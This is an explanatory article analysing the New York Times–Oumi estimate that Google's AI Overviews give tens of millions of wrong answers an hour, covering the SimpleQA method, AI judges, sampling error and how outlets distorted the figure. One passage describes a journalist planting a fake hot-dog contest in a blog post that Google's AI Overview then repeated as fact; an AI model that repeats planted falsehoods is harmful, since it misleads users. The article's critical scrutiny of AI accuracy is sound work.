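# How many wrong answers Google's AI Overviews give: the New York Times–Oumi estimate and the responses to it

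## What did The New York Times report about Google's AI Overviews?

AI Overviews are short summaries that Google's Gemini models write in answer to a search. Google places them above the ordinary links on the results page. On 7 April 2026 The New York Times published a test of how often they are wrong. The AI start-up Oumi ran the test at the newspaper's request and judged about 9 percent of the answers wrong in February 2026. The Times applied that rate to the more than five trillion searches Google handles in a year and estimated that AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour.

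### What an AI Overview is

Google unveiled AI Overviews in May 2023 as Search Generative Experience, an opt-in experiment, according to *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). On 14 May 2024, Google announced in *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024) that it would start rolling out AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, with other countries to follow. Google counted more than a billion users in March 2025, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the number at 2 billion a month that November (Fortune, 2025).

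An AI Overview draws on web searches as well as what the language model learned in training. Google runs several related searches on subtopics of the user's query, a technique it calls query fan-out. Gemini then writes one summary from the results, with links to its sources. Rijo explains that because the models keep looking for supporting pages while they write, these links can include a wider range of pages than the search results listed below the summary.

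AI Overviews appear on some searches, when Google's systems determine that generative AI "can be especially helpful", according to the company's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Users cannot turn the feature off, though after searching they can choose a "Web" filter that leaves only text links. So most people who read an AI Overview never asked for one. It appears above the links, with the fine print "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses" beneath it.

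Wrong answers embarrassed Google within days of the American launch. One overview suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, advice taken from an old forum post. Another, on how many rocks a person should eat, linked to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. In a blog post at the end of May 2024, Google argued that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" as other language-model products do, because the system shows only information that top web results back up. The company blamed the errors on misread queries, misread nuances of language and a shortage of good pages on some subjects. It said the feature's accuracy was on a par with that of featured snippets, the older boxes that display a passage from a web page, but gave no percentage for either. The only rate in the post, a policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with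 an overview, covers harmful or obscene content, not factual errors.

Google also keeps replacing the model that writes AI Overviews, so the 91 percent accuracy that the Times published describes the product only as it was in February 2026. When Oumi first tested the feature in October 2025, Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions. The following month, Google began sending the hardest questions to Gemini 3. Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* reported that Google later made that model the default for all users. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in January* dates this change to January 2026, just before Oumi's second round of testing. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* that a newer model has handled the hardest AI Overview questions since November 2026.

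### Who Oumi is

Oumi stands for Open Universal Machine Intelligence, according to VentureBeat. The company launched publicly in January 2025 with $10 million in seed funding and a free, open-source toolkit for training and testing AI models, according to its launch announcement, Oumi (2025). Manos Koukoumidis, its chief executive and co-founder, had been a senior engineering manager at Google Cloud AI, and his co-founder Oussama Elachqar had worked at Apple. Oumi is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in this case making AI development open.

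Oumi sells a platform for building custom AI models. A customer describes a task in plain language, and the platform generates training data, trains a small model and tests it. Oumi charges by usage. Koukoumidis's pitch, in SiliconANGLE's *Oumi aims to simplify and automate custom AI model development* (2026), is that businesses want to move from large off-the-shelf models to small specialized ones. Oumi launched the platform on 31 March 2026, one week before the Times article.

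The newspaper was interested in Oumi's checking model, HallOumi, which compares a text, sentence by sentence, with the documents it is supposedly based on. For each claim, the model estimates whether the documents support it, points to the relevant passages and gives an explanation (Oumi, 2025). That is close to the job of checking an AI Overview against its links. According to *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account of the work, the Times came across HallOumi, saw this use for it and asked for the study. Oumi checked the links with an unreleased successor, HallOumi++, and used a different judge model (an AI model that grades the output of another AI system), OpenAI's GPT-5, to decide whether the answers were right.

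Oumi had something to gain from a striking result. It sells an alternative to big general-purpose models, and its post about the study offers readers free credits on its new platform. This is a good reason to examine the method closely, but it doesn't make the numbers wrong. The idea for the study also came from the Times, not Oumi.

### The findings

The article, by Mickle, Metz and colleagues, in *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, reported two rounds of testing. In both, Oumi put questions from SimpleQA to Google. SimpleQA is a test that OpenAI published in 2024, with more than 4,000 short factual questions and one reference answer for each. The main results, which also appear in a syndicated copy of the full article, The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, were these:

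| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini version | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
| Google searches | 4,326 | 4,326 |
| Accurate answers | 85% | 91% |
| Error rate | 15% | 9% |
| Ungrounded share of the accurate answers | 37% | 56% |

An overview is ungrounded when the pages it links to do not fully support what it says. The label is separate from right and wrong: a summary can give the correct answer and still contain a claim that none of its sources bears out. Between the two rounds Google's answers became more accurate and harder to check. Multiplying the rows together shows how much the second change outweighed the first. In October about 54 percent of the overviews were both accurate and fully supported by their links, and in February about 40 percent were. (Oumi's own figure for February is 39 percent.)

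The table's figure of 4,326 is the number of searches, and not every search gave Oumi a summary it could grade. Webb breaks down the February results for 1,609 overviews, considerably fewer than readers of the Times would have assumed.

Mickle and colleagues wrote that, with more than five trillion searches a year, Google "provides tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour", or hundreds of thousands every minute. They attributed the calculation to Oumi.

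The article also reported that Oumi examined 5,380 sources cited by the overviews and found that Facebook was the second most cited and Reddit the fourth. Accurate overviews cited Facebook 5 percent of the time and inaccurate ones 7 percent, a gap too small to attribute the errors to Facebook. The reporters compared Oumi's results with Google's own test, in which Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28 percent of the time. They called the results similar, but 28 percent is about three times the 9 percent Oumi found. Google's explanation for the difference is plausible. It tested the model by itself, while an AI Overview draws on search results before answering.

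Google may generate a new summary each time someone enters a query, so two people who ask the same question seconds apart can get different answers, one right and one wrong. The error rate is therefore an average over the answers Google gave on the days of the test, and it doesn't show which SimpleQA questions Google can or can't answer.

### Three wrong answers

The article opens with Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto. Late in 2025 he saw a news story about a possible lawsuit over the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan. He hadn't known that Hogan was dead, so he asked Google when it had happened. Google replied in an AI Overview that there were "no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased". Right beneath it was a Daily Mail article with Hogan's death in the headline. Punwasi's search was not part of Oumi's test. It concerned recent news, and Google had said in 2024 that it aimed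 to keep AI Overviews away from "hard news topics", where freshness matters.

In the next case, the AI Overview was asked when Bob Marley's home in Kingston became a museum and answered 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the opening the next day. The reporters followed the overview's three links. A Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella had photographs from a visit but no opening date, a travel blog was inexact about the date, and the Wikipedia article on the museum gave 1986 in one place and 1987 in another. This error fits Google's 2024 explanation fairly well, since the summary relied on poor pages, one of which contained the wrong year.

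An error about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma is harder to explain that way. Asked what year he entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the AI Overview linked to the hall's own website, which lists Ma among 165 inductees since 1998. Yet the summary, which Gemini wrote, stated that there was no record of his induction.

These mistakes were not equally easy for a reader to catch. Punwasi only had to look down the page. Someone curious about Yo-Yo Ma could have clicked the link and found him in the list. But someone who opened all three Marley links would have found no date in one, a vague date in another and two conflicting dates in the third. Google's advice to double-check answers works only if the links are good enough to check against, so the growing share of ungrounded answers weakens that advice even when the answers are right. "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" Koukoumidis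 asked in the article.

The Star's copy of the article also describes how Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, tested whether he could plant a falsehood. He published a blog post naming himself the winner among technology journalists at a South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later he searched for the best hot-dog eaters in his profession, and Google put him first and cited the invented contest. Google replied that its protections keep out the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples are searches people wouldn't really make. The error rate is a poor measure of this weakness, because Oumi's questions came from a ready-made test and nobody had planted false answers to them online.

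### The two disputes that followed

Google disputed the error rate. "This study has serious holes," its spokesman Ned Adriance said in a statement to the Times. He objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and that its questions do not resemble what people search for. Other readers, as Webb acknowledged, asked how one AI system could be trusted to grade another. The article had already noted that checking thousands of answers efficiently requires an AI judge, which makes mistakes too.

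The other dispute is about multiplying the error rate by the number of searches, and it would remain even if everyone accepted the 9 percent. News outlets soon published different totals based on the same test. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gave up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or roughly 600 million a day. Digital Today, citing the technology site Ars Technica, reported millions an hour and tens of millions a day, far below the Times's figure. Oumi measured its error rate on searches that showed an AI Overview, but the five trillion figure covers all Google searches, including those that show none.

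## How was the error rate measured, and what counted as wrong?

Oumi's error rate is the share of AI Overviews that disagreed with an answer key. The 9 percent rate for February 2026 is based entirely on GPT-5's grading, not on HallOumi++, which checked the summaries against their links.

### The questions

Both the questions and the answer key came from SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built the test. OpenAI had people it calls AI trainers write short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question had to have one indisputable answer. A trainer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. The question had to specify the city or the company. The answer also could not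 change over time, so a question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season.

A second trainer answered every question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept a question only if the two agreed and their sources came from at least two websites. OpenAI estimated that about 3 percent of the remaining answers were still wrong or ambiguous.

The questions are hard on purpose. While writing each one, a trainer looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none of the four was wrong, the trainer had to drop the question and write another. This helps explain why GPT-4o got only 38 percent right when OpenAI tested it without web access.

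It is less clear how hard these questions are for a search engine. A fact that GPT-4 could not recall may be easy to find by searching, and Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) present Google's smaller, rechecked version of the test. They report that models score almost perfectly on this version when they can use tools such as search, and they recommend it only for measuring what a model can recall without such tools. AI Overviews can draw on Google's search results, so their score of 91 percent in February 2026 can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 38 percent.

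### From the search box to a verdict

According to Webb, an automated browser entered each question on Google's ordinary search page. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that testing such products through the regular page is a good method and the only one researchers have, since the companies rarely offer more controlled access.

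If no AI Overview appeared, the program waited a minute and searched again, up to several times. Retrying is a common precaution. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), which includes an audit of AI Overviews on health questions, allowed three attempts per question because Google does not reliably produce an overview on the first. But retrying also means Oumi's sample can include summaries that many people typing the same question would not have seen.

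Once an overview appeared, the browser expanded it, took a screenshot and recorded the links. Text-recognition software converted the screenshot to text. Most links in an AI Overview lead to a particular passage on a page, and the program collected those passages.

GPT-5 then used the reference answer to judge whether the overview answered the question correctly. HallOumi++ judged whether the passages supported each claim in the overview. Finally, someone at Oumi checked a small sample of the verdicts by hand.

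OpenAI's own rules for SimpleQA have three grades. An answer is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if it hedges. Anything else is "not attempted". OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gives the example of a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup, where the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is graded incorrect, and "I don't know" is graded not attempted.

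Oumi published only two grades, correct and incorrect, which add up to 100 percent. Webb doesn't explain what happened to overviews that failed to answer the question, or whether GPT-5 followed OpenAI's rules, so cases like Yo-Yo Ma's remain unclear. OpenAI's instructions count a flat denial, such as "Barack Obama has no children", as incorrect, but a reply that there is no record of Ma's induction could be read as either a denial or a failure to find the answer.

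OpenAI's grading model has trouble with such replies too. Haas and colleagues had it grade the same answers ten times, then read the ones whose grades varied most. These included answers claiming that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find. The model also had trouble with correct answers that contained extra detail, which matters because AI Overviews usually include more than the question requires.

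SimpleQA's original grader could also reject numbers that were almost right. One model said Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, and the grader marked it wrong because the reference answer is 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues rewrote the rules to accept such near misses. About 15 percent of SimpleQA's answers are numbers, so if GPT-5 graded as strictly as the original grader, Oumi's 9 percent includes some errors that hardly any reader would care about.

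### A correct answer and a supported one

The test checks only the fact the question asks for, so the error rate doesn't include overviews that answer the question correctly but get something else wrong. The overview that dated the Bob Marley Museum to 1987 counted as wrong. If it had given the correct year, 1986, but put the museum on the wrong street, it would have counted as correct.

HallOumi++ checked whether everything in the overview was supported, but not whether it was true. Webb nevertheless calls unsupported claims hallucinations, a word most readers take to mean falsehoods.

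Webb's counts for February 2026 combine the two measures as follows, with the number of incorrect overviews worked out by subtraction:

| Result | AI Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |
| Total | 1,609 | 100% |

The first row is about 40 percent by the Times's figures, instead of 39, because the Times put the ungrounded share of correct overviews at 56 percent. In Oumi's full February data, that share was 57 percent (842 of 1,472).

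The 56 percent seems to come from another of Webb's charts, which compares October and February on the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews in both rounds. In that chart, 37 percent of the October overviews and 56 percent of the February ones were correct but ungrounded. The Times reported the same two numbers, but The Star's copy of the article gives them as shares of the correct overviews, while Oumi's chart gives them as shares of all overviews. As shares of the correct overviews, they would be slightly higher, at about 42 and 60 percent. The reported rise in ungrounded answers appears to rest on these 158 questions, not on 4,326.

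Oumi's headline, "50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy", adds a third number. Webb defines a trustworthy overview as one that is correct and fully supported. By that definition 61 percent were untrustworthy, so the headline understates Oumi's own result. The 50 percent is probably rounded from the 52 percent that were correct but ungrounded, which leaves out the wrong answers. But "untrustworthy" is a harsh word for the 61 percent, since about six in seven of them answered the question correctly.

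An overview counts as ungrounded if even one claim is unsupported, so longer overviews are more likely to fail. HallOumi++ identified 4,876 claims in the 1,609 overviews, about three in each, and classified 67 percent of the claims as supported. If each claim had an independent two-in-three chance of support, only 30 percent of three-claim overviews would be grounded. The actual share was higher because the unsupported claims were concentrated in some of the overviews. If Gemini 3 wrote more sentences than Gemini 2, the ungrounded share would rise even if each sentence were as well supported as before. Webb gives the number of claims only for February, so longer overviews remain a possible explanation for the difference between the two versions.

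Oumi also compared each claim only with the linked passages and the page titles and addresses, not with the rest of the page. A claim backed up by the next paragraph of the source could therefore count as unsupported. Webb concedes that Google may draw on other parts of the page, or on sources it doesn't show. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected the full content of cited pages and found only 11 percent of claims unsupported. Having the full pages may be part of the reason for the lower figure, although the study also used different searches.

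Whether a claim counts as supported also depends on how much a reader is allowed to infer. Oumi designed the original HallOumi to check claims without making assumptions. HallOumi++ has finer labels, including "inferred" and "common knowledge", but Webb doesn't say whether Oumi counted claims with those labels as supported. If it didn't, some of the unsupported third consists of statements that few people would want a source for.

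A matching source does not guarantee a correct answer. The cited passages supported about half of the claims in incorrect overviews and 68 percent of those in correct ones.

### Which overviews Oumi kept

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, which matches the number of searches in each round, so Oumi evidently ran the whole set. Its February results cover 1,609 of them, or 37 percent. Oumi analyzed an overview only if every one of its links led to a specific passage and the program could find that passage. A single link to a PDF or a whole page ruled the overview out. The other 2,717 questions either produced no AI Overview after several tries or produced one that didn't meet this requirement. Webb doesn't say how many fell into each group, so we can't tell from Oumi's data how often Google displays an overview, even for SimpleQA questions.

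The requirement makes sense for judging whether sources support an overview, since HallOumi++ needed the text of the sources. But GPT-5 needed only the overview and the reference answer to judge correctness, so Oumi could have graded every overview it captured. Instead, the 91 percent figure covers only overviews chosen for the format of their links.

Whether this raises or lowers the measured error rate is unclear. Overviews that cite exact passages may be better sourced than the rest, in which case the true error rate on SimpleQA was above 9 percent. Or the discarded overviews may have relied more on official PDFs and been more accurate. The 158 questions that met the requirement in both rounds had error rates of 11 percent in October and 6 percent in February, compared with 15 and 9 percent in the full results. This is slight evidence that the requirement favors questions Google handles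 well, but with so few questions the difference could easily be chance.

### How well the judge models did

In the one hand-check result Webb reports, HallOumi made no false positive judgments and about 3 percent false negatives on 25 accurate overviews. At three claims each, those overviews contain about 75 claims, so 3 percent is a couple of claims at most.

This is weak evidence for the ungrounded share and no evidence for the error rate, which depends on the other judge model. Webb says Oumi also checked the correctness verdicts by hand, but gives no result. The most useful check would have been to read the 137 overviews that GPT-5 marked incorrect, few enough for one person to read, and count how many really were incorrect.

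It is unclear which model Oumi checked by hand. Webb names GPT-5 as the judge of correctness in the diagram and description of the procedure, but refers to "the judgements of GPT-4" in the passage about the hand check. This is probably a slip, but if it isn't, Oumi checked a different model from the one that produced the published grades.

Oumi's earlier tests of HallOumi showed lower accuracy than the hand check. On the company's own benchmark, the version released in 2025 had a balanced accuracy of 74.8 percent, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims. It did better than the much larger models Oumi compared it with, but still made many mistakes. Webb says HallOumi++ is more accurate but gives no score. The short passages behind AI Overviews may also be easier to check than the documents in the benchmark.

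GPT-5's task was simpler, because comparing a short fact with a known answer takes little judgment. Wei and colleagues read 300 grades given by OpenAI's grading model and disagreed with two. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, GPT-5 graded answers against a key, and its grades matched those produced by fixed rules 99.3 percent of the time. But those answers were whole numbers, which are easier to grade than a paragraph from Google.

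Even a very good grader distorts a small error rate. If GPT-5 misjudged 1 percent of the correct overviews and 1 percent of the incorrect ones, its mistakes would add 0.9 percentage points to the measured error rate and subtract only 0.1, because there are about ten times as many correct overviews.

### The sampling error

Part of the uncertainty comes from testing a limited number of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for calculating it when each answer is marked right or wrong. For an error rate *p* and *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate.

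With an error rate of 9 percent and the 4,326 searches in the Times article, the standard error is √(0.09 × 0.91/4,326), or 0.44 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error is 0.85 points either way, which gives a range of roughly 8.1 to 9.9 percent. With the 1,609 overviews that Oumi actually analyzed, the margin is 1.4 points and the range is 7.6 to 10.4 percent.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but some of SimpleQA's are not. Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. If Google gets one of these wrong because of a poor source, it may get others wrong for the same reason, in which case the 119 questions provide less information than 119 unrelated ones would. Miller found that allowing for related questions can triple the standard error, but his extreme case was a reading test with more than 9,600 questions about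 only 588 passages. SimpleQA is much less repetitive.

Variation in Google's answers to the same question is less of a problem here. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that the sources behind AI Overviews vary more between two runs of the same search than ordinary Google results do. Oumi seems to have graded only one overview per question in each round, but the random variation averages out over many questions, and the formula already accounts for it. Asking each question several times would have narrowed the margin of error. In one of Miller's examples, asking twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third.

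The margins are much wider for the 158 questions in both rounds. If the rounds are treated as separate samples, the 19-point rise in ungrounded answers has a margin of about 11 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Accuracy on these questions rose by 5 points with a margin of 6, which is not enough to show an improvement without the results from the larger set of questions.

These margins describe how much the figures might change if Oumi repeated the test with similar questions and treated them the same way. They don't cover mistakes by GPT-5 or mistakes in the answer key, which OpenAI estimates affect about 3 percent of the questions. They also don't cover the overviews that Oumi left out, which could matter more than either. If half of the 2,717 missing questions did produce an AI Overview, and 18 percent of those overviews were wrong (twice the reported rate), the overall error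 rate would be about 13 percent. If 4.5 percent of them were wrong instead, it would be just under 7 percent.

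## How did a 9 percent error rate become tens of millions of wrong answers an hour?

The search total used in the hourly estimate comes from one sentence in a Google blog post for advertisers, published thirteen months before the Times article.

### Where the five trillion comes from

Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's advertising and shopping business, wrote in *AI, personalization and the future of shopping* (2025), "We already see more than 5 trillion searches on Google annually." The post, dated 3 March 2025, was a pitch to companies that might buy ads. A footnote cites internal Google data from January 2025. Srinivasan didn't define a search or say which twelve months the count covers.

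It is unclear, for example, whether the total includes searches that start with a photo instead of words. Google Lens, the company's tool for these searches, handles more than 25 billion a month, according to the Daily Tribune's *Google powers up in scam war* (2026). That is about 300 billion a year, or 6 percent of five trillion, so the total would be much the same either way.

Google had last given an annual figure in 2016, when it said it handled "trillions" of searches. It confirmed to Search Engine Land that this meant at least two trillion, according to the site's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*. In 2012 the company had put the number at 100 billion a month, or 1.2 trillion a year.

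Hours after Srinivasan's post, Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the market research company SparkToro, published an outside estimate of 5.9 trillion in SparkToro's *New Research*. He started from the browsing records of American desktop users, collected by the data company Datos. Those who used Google at all made an average of 126 searches a month. Fishkin multiplied this by the number of people in the world who search Google, which he worked out from 5.35 billion internet users, the 81 percent of them who use a search engine each month, and Google's 90.15 percent share of the market:

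126 × 5.35 billion × 0.81 × 0.9015 ≈ 492 billion searches a month, or 5.9 trillion a year

Fishkin thought the result a little high, because Americans search more than most people. But Datos counted a search only once if the same person repeated it on the same day, which lowered the result. Fishkin also had to assume that people search as much on phones as on desktop computers, because the Datos records leave out phone apps. With this many approximations, the estimate came within a fifth of Google's number partly by luck. Still, it makes it unlikely that Google's figure is badly wrong.

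Google doesn't appear to have given a newer total. Google (2025) repeated "over 5 trillion" in its review of the year's popular searches, and the Daily Tribune still reported about five trillion in March 2026. The real number has probably grown. Pichai said that queries were "at an all-time high" in the first quarter of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. In October he announced the fastest annual query growth in five years but gave neither a total nor a growth rate (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, also didn't break the growth down by product, so some of it may come from AI Mode, Google's separate chatbot-style search, rather than searches that could show an AI Overview.

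The Times was therefore using a figure that was more than a year old and probably too low. Google's published totals imply average growth of 11 or 12 percent a year since 2012. Even at 10 percent annual growth, a rate of five trillion searches a year in January 2025 would have risen to about 5.5 trillion by the time of Oumi's second test.

### The multiplication

A year has 8,760 hours, so five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. Search Engine Land had already done this division in March 2025. Nine percent of 571 million is 51 million. Many articles round the error rate to one in ten, which gives 57 million. In other units:

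| Period | Google searches | Wrong answers at 9% | Wrong answers at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | 9.5 million | 0.86 million | 0.95 million |
| Hour | 571 million | 51 million | 57 million |
| Day | 13.7 billion | 1.2 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Year | 5 trillion | 450 billion | 500 billion |

The Times's "tens of millions" an hour and "hundreds of thousands" a minute both match the table.

The estimate stays in the tens of millions of wrong answers an hour when the inputs change. With 5.5 trillion searches a year it is 57 million, and with Fishkin's 5.9 trillion it is 61 million. Sampling error in Oumi's test puts the error rate between 7.6 and 10.4 percent, which gives a range of 43 to 59 million. October's error rate of 15 percent would have given 86 million.

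The count leaves out overviews that gave the right answer but got something else wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions a possible case from the Times article, an overview that gave the right age at death for the former baseball pitcher Dick Drago but the wrong date of death. Including such overviews would raise the total, but Oumi's data isn't enough to work out by how much.

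### The missing factor

The full calculation needs three numbers:

wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × display share × error rate

The display share is the fraction of searches that show an AI Overview at all. Multiplying only the other two numbers gives the right result if the display share is 100 percent, in other words if every Google search produces an overview. The Star's copy of the article has no display share in it and no mention of this premise. (The calculation also assumes that overviews on ordinary searches are wrong as often as overviews on SimpleQA questions, which is a separate problem.)

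AI Overviews appear only on some searches, according to Google's help page, so the premise that every search produces one is false. Other public numbers also suggest this. Fishkin's calculation implies that about 3.9 billion people search Google in a month, while Google counted about 2 billion monthly users of AI Overviews in 2025. If both figures are roughly right, nearly half of the people who used Google in a given month didn't see an overview. Fishkin also describes American searches as "navigational-heavy", which means that people often type the name of a website just to get to it. In those searches, there is no question for Google to answer wrongly.

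Ortiz wrote in July 2026 that the Times's totals are hard to pin down because not every search triggers an overview. Most of the April coverage didn't mention this problem.

It is less certain that Oumi made the mistake. The Times credited the company with the calculation but didn't show how it was done, and Webb's account of the study gives no hourly figure. There would be 20 million wrong answers an hour if at least 39 percent of searches showed an AI Overview, and 10 million if at least 20 percent did. Oumi may therefore have allowed for searches without an overview and still ended up in the tens of millions.

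But readers of the article had only two numbers to work with, an accuracy of about nine in ten and five trillion searches a year. Anyone who used them to estimate the number of wrong answers would have gotten more than 50 million an hour, with no hint that the calculation was missing something.

Chandler, writing for TechRepublic, did include a display share, assuming that AI Overviews appear on 50 percent of searches. His estimate of 225 billion false summaries a year is therefore half of the 450 billion in the table above. He gave no source for the 50 percent, but because he stated it, readers with a better figure can redo the calculation.

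### How the number changed as outlets repeated it

Futurism repeated the Times's two figures. TechSpot made its own calculation using an error rate of one in ten and reported "more than 57 million inaccurate answers each hour", or nearly a million a minute. The arithmetic is correct, but 57 million looks more exact than it is. The same article gives the accuracy as 91 percent, and rounding the error rate up from 9 percent to 10 adds almost 6 million wrong answers an hour.

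Popular Science's *Study* gives the estimate as tens of millions of wrong answers an hour in its text but "millions" in its headline. It also gives the number of annual searches as more than four trillion in the subheading and more than five trillion in the text, where it presents Google's 2025 figure as a forecast for 2026. This discrepancy matters little to the estimate, because 9 percent of four trillion searches a year is still 41 million an hour.

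Other outlets changed the figure. The Decoder reported millions of wrong answers an hour. Ars Technica reported millions an hour in its headline and tens of millions a day in its text. Search Engine Land reported tens of millions an hour in its text, matching the Times, but "millions of inaccurate answers every day" in its subheading. The table below converts these figures to a common unit and compares them with the 51 million an hour that the simple multiplication gives. In the table, "millions" means fewer than 10 million and "tens of millions" means fewer than 100 million.

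| Outlet | Printed figure | Per hour | Compared with 51 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | tens of millions an hour | tens of millions | agrees |
| TechSpot | more than 57 million an hour | 57 million | agrees, at a 10% error rate |
| Chandler | 616.4 million a day | 26 million | agrees, at a 50% display share |
| The Decoder | millions an hour | under 10 million | at least 5 times too low |
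| Ars Technica, headline | millions an hour | under 10 million | at least 5 times too low |
| Ars Technica, text | tens of millions a day | under 4.2 million | at least 12 times too low |
| Search Engine Land, text | tens of millions an hour | tens of millions | agrees |
| Search Engine Land, subheading | millions a day | under 0.42 million | more than 120 times too low |

The low versions are all technically true, since 51 million is also "millions". But hardly anyone would describe 1.2 billion wrong answers a day as "millions a day", and readers will picture a much smaller number.

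The most likely explanation for the figure in Ars Technica's text is that "an hour" became "a day" while "tens of millions" stayed the same, which would make the figure too low by a factor of 24. Readers wouldn't have noticed the slip by comparing the text with the headline, because the two are compatible. For example, 50 million a day is about 2 million an hour. Search Engine Land's two versions do conflict, since even 20 million wrong answers an hour would be 480 million a day.

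The smaller figures could in principle be right if few Google searches showed an AI Overview. At a 9 percent error rate, the share of searches showing one could be no more than about 8 percent for "tens of millions a day" to be right, and would have to be below 1 percent for "millions a day". None of these outlets gave such a low share as the reason for its number.

The choice of unit also affects how large a correct figure seems. Chandler's headline gave hundreds of millions of inaccurate answers a day, which sounds worse than the Times's tens of millions an hour, even though his total is half of what the Times's inputs give.

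Some retellings turned an estimate of wrong answers into a claim about people. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026), the claim was that "millions of people" are getting inaccurate information. Oumi graded answers and had no data on how many people saw them. One person can receive several wrong answers in a day, so a number of answers can't be converted into a number of people without knowing how searches are distributed among users. In Fishkin's data, that distribution is very uneven. The average American desktop user in the Datos records made 126 Google searches a month, but the median was 53, because a minority search far more than everyone else.

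The largest error came from Feedbagel, a site that summarizes news articles. Its summary of Landymore's *Analysis Finds Google's AI Overviews Serve Misinformation at Massive Scale* put the number of incorrect answers at roughly five trillion. That is the number of Google searches a year, about eleven times the 450 billion wrong answers that a 9 percent error rate would give. The figure would be correct only if every search showed an AI Overview and every overview was wrong.

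## How many searches show an AI Overview, and what does that do to the estimate?

By most counts from 2026, fewer than half of Google searches show an AI Overview, so the 51 million wrong answers an hour calculated from the Times's numbers is at least double what it should be. Two tracking companies reported shares of 43 and 48 percent in July 2026, which lower the total to between 22 and 25 million an hour. In February 2026, when Oumi ran its second test, the share was probably lower and the total closer to 15 million.

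Multiplying searches an hour by the display share and the error rate gives the exact number of wrong answers an hour only if the display share is weighted by how often people enter each query, and the error rate by how often Google shows an overview for it. Suppose people enter query *i* a total of *vᵢ* times an hour, Google shows an overview on a fraction *dᵢ* of those searches, and a fraction *eᵢ* of those overviews are wrong. The number of wrong answers an hour is then Σ*vᵢdᵢeᵢ*. To get this total from the three factors, the display share has to be Σ*vᵢdᵢ*/Σ*vᵢ* and the error rate Σ*vᵢdᵢeᵢ*/Σ*vᵢdᵢ*. Oumi instead counted each question once, and most companies that measure the display share do the same with their queries.

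### Has Google published its display share?

Google doesn't appear to have published the share of searches that show an AI Overview, but it has given a figure to a regulator. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law in the United Kingdom, collected data on AI Overviews for its October 2025 decision on Google's search business. The final version of the CMA's *Appendix B* has a chart of the British display rate from June 2024 to July 2025. The 2025 data cover every query, so they are a complete count rather than an estimate. But the CMA redacted the percentages in the public text, along with the word indicating whether the rate rose or fell.

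The rest of the text gives rough limits. In June 2025 ChatGPT received between 10 and 20 percent as many British queries as Google Search did, and the CMA found that AI Overviews appeared on more queries than ChatGPT received. AI Overviews therefore appeared on more than 10 percent of Google's British queries. A footnote in the June 2025 draft of the CMA's *Appendix B* gives an upper limit for December 2024. AI assistants and the AI summaries on Google and Bing together answered 10 to 20 percent as many queries as Google received in Britain, so AI Overviews alone appeared on fewer than 20 percent. These limits are old, and Britain accounts for only about 4 percent of Google's searches worldwide.

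The numbers that Google does publish are easy to mistake for the share of searches that show an AI Overview. Pichai said that AI Overviews were driving "over 10% more queries globally" for the types of queries that show them. That figure describes how much more people search when Google offers overviews. As Digiday pointed out, it doesn't mean that overviews account for 10 percent of all queries.

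Google also reported 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews at its 2026 developer conference, according to Peec AI's *How often Google AI Overviews appears*. Someone who sees a single overview in a month counts as a user. If each of the 2.5 billion saw only one, overviews would appear on 0.6 percent of searches.

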